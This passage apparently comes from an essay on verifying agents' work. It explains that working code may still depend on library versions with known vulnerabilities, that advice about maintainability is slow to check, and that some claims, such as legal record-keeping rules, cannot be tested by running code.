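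Security has a similar problem. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* examines code that works but specifies library versions with known weaknesses. Ordinary tests won't reveal these weaknesses, so an agent also needs to check a list of known vulnerabilities, which can include only those that someone has found and published. Advice about which library will be easiest to maintain is even harder to check, because the evidence may take years to appear.

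Some claims have no program to run at all, such as how long the law requires an employer to keep drivers' working-time records.
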